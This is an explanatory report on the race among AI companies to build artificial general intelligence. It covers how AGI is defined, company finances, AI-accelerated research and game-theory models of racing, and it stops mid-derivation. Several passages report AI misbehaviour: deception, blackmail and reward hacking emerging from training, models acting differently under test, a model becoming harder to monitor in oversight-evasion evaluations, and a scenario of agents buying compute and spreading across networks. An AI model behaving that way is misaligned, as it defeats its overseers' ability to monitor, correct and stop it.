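# The race to build artificial general intelligence and the concern that developers are outpacing their control

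## What artificial general intelligence is and who is trying to build it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Some of their leaders expect it within two or three years, and OpenAI's president believes it is already here. Leaders at several of these companies admit they do not yet know how to control such a system, and many think no company can safely slow down alone.

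The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than any of the companies trying to build it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who wrote about systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any kind of operation. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

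### How the developers define AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must do many kinds of work well without a person directing each step. In *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues saw some merit in this definition because economic value can be measured. But they noted that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that legal or social barriers may keep a system from doing a job it is capable of.

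The Decoder, an AI news site, relayed a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial condition to their contract's definition of AGI, requiring it to generate returns of about $100 billion for early investors. OpenAI has since said that the contract no longer contains a provision triggered by AGI.

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be much better or worse at the rest. It does not need a body. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, because a company might build a very capable system and still choose to keep a person in charge of each task.

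| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks | What Morris and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Many earlier definitions of AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Wider job displacement |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's definition of AGI |
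| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues published the scale without a test, leaving open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since suggested testing ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, with private tasks that no model has seen in training. They propose comparing the results with those of adults who have finished secondary school, a lower bar than skilled adults. They also concede that there are not yet good tests of attention, learning and several other faculties. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that no settled procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests, so the laboratory that wrote the scale can still revise it at its own discretion.

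Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote instead about "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can and work on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It would also run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The OpenAI and DeepMind definitions leave out speed and the number of copies, so a single brilliant system that was slow and too expensive to copy might count as AGI without being powerful AI.

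Outside the companies, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems against that standard from 0% to 100%.

### One model under several definitions

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was Huang's second such declaration that year, and TechSpot pointed out that he had a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models (*Jensen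 Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared Astra with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and found clear progress on autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. A model with those scores can do a good deal of office work by itself, but the scores do not establish that it outperforms people at most paid work, as the charter's definition requires. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra is AGI.

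On DeepMind's scale, a model that matched the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks would be "Competent AGI." It would still fall short of OpenAI's threshold, which Morris and colleagues place two levels higher, and further short of Amodei's standard, which is the ability of a Nobel laureate.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, does not think that AGI has arrived. Tom's Guide, in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, reported in October 2026, after Astra's release, that he expected it in two to three years. He uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which asks whether an AI could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 using only what people knew by 1901 (Exame, *Demis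 Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026). In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and said that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition.

Test conditions can matter as much as the definition of AGI. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% under the standard procedure, which deletes that reasoning after each move. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said the result was not proof of AGI because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, Business Standard reported.

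OpenAI's leaders also treat the term as imprecise. *GPT-6 Astra*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch. Brockman described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". That remark led Siegler (2026) to conclude in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term. An announcement that AGI has arrived therefore conveys little unless it comes with a definition and a test.

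The models' abilities are easier to establish. By December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, using software to pursue a goal through many steps. Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that, days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The models' abilities remain uneven. In April 2026 Hassabis named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems that researchers still had to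 solve.

### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Morris and colleagues define it strictly, as AI that outperforms every human, while some bills in Congress define it more broadly.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Control is people's ability to monitor, correct, restrict and shut down the system. Developers want both because each protects against a failure of the other. A badly aligned model may do little harm if its operators notice in time and can switch it off. If control fails, a well-aligned model may still cause no trouble.

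Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. This could happen without any single dramatic act of rebellion. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched a scenario in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Parts of the loop already exist. In January 2026 AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". Amodei thought in January that models might build their successors without human help within one or two years. The loop is incomplete because people still take part in the work, but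 the faster it runs, the less time they have to check one model before it helps make the next.

Control is a technical problem because developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The parameters start out more or less random. A training program gives the model enormous amounts of text, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicts the next piece and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Later stages reinforce answers and actions that score well with human or automated graders. Whatever goals the model acquires are spread across its parameters, not written in the training program, and nobody can yet read them reliably.

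In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares training an AI to growing something and lists some unintended results, including deception, blackmail, and "cheating" by hacking the software in which a model works. Amodei disagrees with people who think training must inevitably produce an AI that seeks power. He says their argument assumes a machine with one narrow goal, whereas real models absorb many humanlike personas from the text they learn from. But he also rejects the claim that a machine will do only what its makers trained it to do, and he regards misalignment as a real risk that is hard to address. The disagreement is about how likely dangerous behaviour is, and inspecting the code cannot resolve it.

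Testing can only partly resolve it, because a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fried reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and had described the decline in monitorability as serious.

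### The companies and their reasons for starting

The founders of at least three of the companies below (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) started them partly because they worried about who would build AGI first or how carefully it would be built. The founders of the others gave mostly different reasons.

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded **DeepMind** in London in 2010, when few companies spoke openly about AGI. Their plan was to first "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014. Hassabis now chairs DeepMind and is chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet, after a change of role announced in August 2026.

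**OpenAI (2015).** OpenAI's founders feared Google from the start. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its founding announcement that December, OpenAI expressed the idea more gently, writing that once human-level AI came within reach, a leading laboratory should put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. By 2017 the founders were also worried about each other. Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, for himself and Brockman, that they shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and that OpenAI should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development could become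 a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to assist a rival under certain conditions.

In 2021, Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, a company centred on safety research. In a 2023 statement of its core views, Anthropic warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy AI systems they cannot trust. It has explained its own participation by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Critics can reply that every new entrant makes the race harder to stop.

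**xAI (2023).** Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI five years later. Its official aim was to understand the universe, but in a Fox News interview before the launch, Musk said he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft.

Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, they said safe superintelligence would be their only product and promised to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. They did not name any rivals, but competition between developers creates such pressure.

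In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs inside Meta, an established company. In a public letter, he promised each user a "personal superintelligence" and contrasted this with the plans of others in the industry to direct the technology centrally. He focused more on who would direct superintelligence than on who would build it first.

**The main Chinese developers.** Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with a hedge fund's backing, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, the same year. Alibaba develops its Qwen models in-house. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that China could not remain a follower in AI forever. All four companies have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The companies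 cannot recall these models once they are released.

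## How the leading AI companies compete

AI companies compete for money, computing power, staff and customers, and gaining one helps them gain the others. Revenue pays for computing power, which is used to train better models, which attract more customers. The models also do a growing share of the research behind their successors. Anthropic gives the clearest view of the costs because it published its accounts in October 2026, before a planned public share sale.

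### Money and computing power

Developers need specialised chips both to train a model and to run it for customers, and they reserve much of this capacity years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The commitments run until 2045 and equal about 27 times the company's revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

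Some of Anthropic's spending goes to rivals. It has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, formerly Musk's xAI, up to $120.5 billion under terms that run into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Amazon is to receive at least $110 billion by April 2036. Google may receive up to $114.5 billion through 2033, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Google and SpaceXAI therefore gain when Anthropic grows, even if its Claude models take customers from their own models.

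Running short of computing power is expensive too. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. The purchase helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Most of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion for the nine months through September was an accounting effect, because the recorded cost of notes that investors can convert into shares rose with the company's value.

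So far investors have been willing to pay for growth. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $65 billion in a single round five years later, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, dated 17 November 2026, the company proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees.

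Its competitors are raising money on a similar scale. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* mentions Meta's plan to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and a $40 billion deal between SpaceX and the investment firm Apollo for leasing AI chips and servers. SpaceX, which builds rockets as well as AI, had already raised about $86 billion in a share offering in June. Many investors now doubt that the spending will pay off quickly, and AI shares have fallen around the world. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical Los Angeles Times column, quotes one doubter, Apollo's Torsten Slok, as saying that AI has brought no financial return to American companies outside the technology sector.

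### Customers and staff

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from about 145% in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to several unpopular Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, a company's growth can slow within a single quarter after releasing a weaker model than its rival.

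Anthropic's known strength is mostly with businesses. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with it over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier, and around 250 had spent at least $10 million. OpenAI and Google reach many more individuals. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, a looser measure that includes people who open the app only once or twice a month. Todd estimated in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

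Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up about 170% in a year in which its revenue rose by about 1,200%. Claude now writes most of the company's code. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These trades were hypothetical, but a company that once competed mainly to hire researchers now has reason to spend part of its hiring budget on chips.

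### What each company sells, withholds and gives away

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to the public and model access to developers. It has kept at least one model stronger than Astra to itself, but it publishes a good deal about its research. In November it released a record of how well its base models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports.

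Anthropic is more guarded about its research and has been more willing to restrict a product. In April 2026 it released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work, because of what the model could do.

Google has a research laboratory, a consumer app, a large computing business and an investment in Anthropic, so it can profit from the AI boom in more ways than OpenAI or Anthropic can. SpaceXAI also develops models and rents out computing capacity. Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, sells computing power to Anthropic and develops its own models. Meta is aiming at consumers. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its Muse agent within a month and a half, CNA reported.

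The main Chinese developers give away their trained models, while the American companies charge for theirs. Todd expects this competition to keep the price of AI below its value to customers, leaving the American companies with less to spend on the next model.

### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equaled about four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

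Public scores also lag behind the models companies have internally. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Comparing released models therefore shows where the race stood some weeks or months earlier.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

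The American and Chinese governments disagree about how Chinese companies stay so close to their American rivals. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is not in itself illegal, and developers often do it with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders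 cannot settle this from benchmark scores, because a model distilled from Claude may score the same as one that reached that level independently.

A company that wants to train its own model on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation, usually has to buy those outputs. Anthropic therefore earns revenue from a practice it has been trying to limit. It has not disclosed how much, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

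### AI research by AI at OpenAI

A lead of a few months would matter much more if the leading company's models could improve themselves in that time. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how far such self-improvement has progressed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes the work behind a new model. Researchers think of an improvement, write tests to judge it and build the software to try it at scale. They look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, then add the ideas that worked to a main training run. A failure at any point can delay everything else.

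OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

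OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November puts numbers on the agents' success. In March they completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and in October they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
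| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

OpenAI explained in September that it had used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at real tasks from its researchers, and had grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Real tasks are a better guide than a benchmark to what agents can do at work, but researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices change as the models improve. OpenAI concedes that this may account for some of the increase (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). These changes could also hide some improvement if researchers have begun to hand over harder work.

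The success rates help to explain the word "intern". A system that fails most four-to-eight-hour tasks when left alone can finish work lasting several days only if a person keeps intervening. Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest tenth of users reached about $23,000. Agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited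 Codex with key insights, and another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

None of these figures measures how fast research as a whole is moving. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR writing in a personal capacity, considers a case in which work other than coding takes half of a researcher's time and cannot be shortened. Even instant coding could then at most double the researcher's output. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had much more computing power by then than in 2025.

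OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods and sets of models differ, but it suggests that doubling the agents' success rate has not yet come close to doubling OpenAI's rate of progress.

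### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reached a higher figure for Anthropic. Its staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

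For its central estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and fitted one growth rate to scores from before October 2025 and another to scores since. The second rate was 1.9 times the first, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR says this may be lower because the earlier figures for Anthropic are too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

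Unreleased models make a large difference to the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. It is much less sure of its guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them around twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since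 2023, apparently because of models trained to reason at length before they answer. That change in method did not require AI to do the research.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated future progress if AI takes over more of the research. It found no significant bottleneck likely to halt progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

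Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, though it accepts free use of their models. It also contradicted Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks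 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it thought Anthropic might already have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds by July.

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from these figures. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. He thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's result is compatible with much of this, since it applies only to well-specified tasks. Their real disagreement is over whether messier work will hold back the rest, and neither OpenAI's figures nor METR's are enough to settle that yet. Naam has little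 to say about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

### The case for taking part

Anthropic justifies its part in the race by saying that careful developers should be among the leaders. This argument assumes that a company's absence would change little and that its presence at the front makes the outcome safer. Governments make the same argument at the national level about China.

On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models for security reasons. Over the following week the chips assigned to those models fell by 59.2%, but its researchers moved other work onto the idle hardware and offset about 85% of the decline. This suggests that if one developer withdrew from the race, its suppliers could probably rent the capacity to the others, because chips are valuable. But OpenAI measured this inside one company over one week, and a withdrawal would also remove researchers,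 ideas and a large source of money.

Anthropic's finances seriously weaken the claim that its absence would change little. Its payments help SpaceXAI and Google build data centres. If American accusations are correct, its models may also have helped Chinese developers catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a commercial reason to respond quickly when the other takes the lead. With $17 billion in quarterly revenue, Anthropic has very likely had some effect on its competitors' pace.

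Anthropic's defenders can accept all this and still argue that its care is worth the extra speed. The company held back Mythos Preview and gave METR access to internal data that few companies would show an outsider. Ordinary shareholders also cannot push it to move faster, because a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. But the trust cannot cancel hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills, and Anthropic roughly doubled its pace during a period when its chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

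Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn considers this circular, because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The reasoning is sound if defenders get a new capability first and can trust the model that provides it. Open-weight models are about three months behind overall and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so defenders get a head start, but they have little time to find and repair weaknesses before others can run a similar model without supervision. OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

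Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its research may advance its models faster than it can develop safety measures for them. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates that research. He adds that Anthropic is willing to admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

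## Why companies that fear the outcome still speed up

If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic will slow down only when the rest of the industry does, the company faces a problem that game theorists have studied since 1950. A company's best choice depends on what its rivals do, so it can believe the race is dangerous and still gain by speeding up. Economists have built several models of AI development to find out when this happens. In most of them, a company that slows down alone achieves little or ends up worse off. The models differ on whether greater danger would make it easier for companies to slow down together.

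### Two companies that can build or pause

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each scores 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner of the race gains 10 points, the loser loses 10, and a catastrophe takes 90 from each. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the race itself gives each an average score of 0. But the winner may lose control of its AI, and then both suffer the catastrophe.

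| The company | Its rival | Company's average payoff at 5% risk of catastrophe | At 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Pauses | Builds | −14 | −26 |
| Builds | Builds | −4.5 | −18 |

A company that builds alone at 5% risk, for example, has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 90, for an average gain of 5.

At 5% risk, the company does better by building, whether or not its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the rival pauses, and −4.5 instead of −14 if the rival builds. The rival faces the same payoffs, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both build and get −4.5, although each would have preferred the 0 they would have got if both had paused.

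At 20% risk, a company does better to pause if its rival pauses, but it still does better to build if its rival builds. Both pausing and both building are therefore stable outcomes, and both companies prefer the one in which both pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. Each company would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

With these payoffs, the game changes at 10% risk, because a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that the change would come at 1% if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad. How bad losing the race would be doesn't affect this threshold, since a company whose rival has paused cannot lose. Fear of coming second matters only when a company doubts that its rival will pause.

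Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same two games in a model of two countries. Each country can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other a smaller benefit B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

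(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a coordination game if the left side is smaller than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, so restraint can be stable once the shared cost exceeds 16. If the follower could copy most of the leader's work, B might rise to 60 and the threshold would fall to 8. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that coming second may cost less than many developers fear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that people may overestimate what the winner gains, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

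The gap between competitors also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models rival countries. When the two sides in its model are nearly level, the most common case is that a race is the only stable outcome.

### Why greater danger may not help

In the table, a company whose rival builds does better by building too, at either level of risk. Its expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not it builds (4.5 at the lower risk and 18 at the higher), so its choice affects only who wins.

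In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to deploy AGI. Each side therefore counts the harm from a shared catastrophe whether or not it deploys, so that harm cancels out of its decision. Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. He predicts that even serious accidents, short of an existential one, would not stop the race.

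Abraham and colleagues' more hopeful result applies when both sides choose before either has accelerated, whereas Tan assumes that a rival will accelerate by default. Which model fits depends on whether companies still believe their own restraint could change what the others do.

The cancellation also requires that a second builder adds no danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if only the rival builds, and a company that joined the race would raise it above about 29%. The company would then do better to stay out, because 29% of 90 is slightly more than the 26 it loses by pausing alone. Two laboratories training dangerous systems could plausibly create more risk than one, particularly if the losing laboratory's AI could also escape.

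Tan proposes two ways to eliminate the suicide region. One is to make the company that causes a catastrophe liable for the harm to both players, which is twice what each one suffers. The other is to make the winner share the prize. Tan concedes that a court could not collect damages after human extinction, but the threat of liability might still deter a careless deployment that is more likely to cause a smaller disaster.

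### Trading safety for speed

Companies decide how much care to take as well as whether to build or pause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) treats safety as something each team can give up to go faster. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

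A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. An extra win is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

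s = μ/(en)

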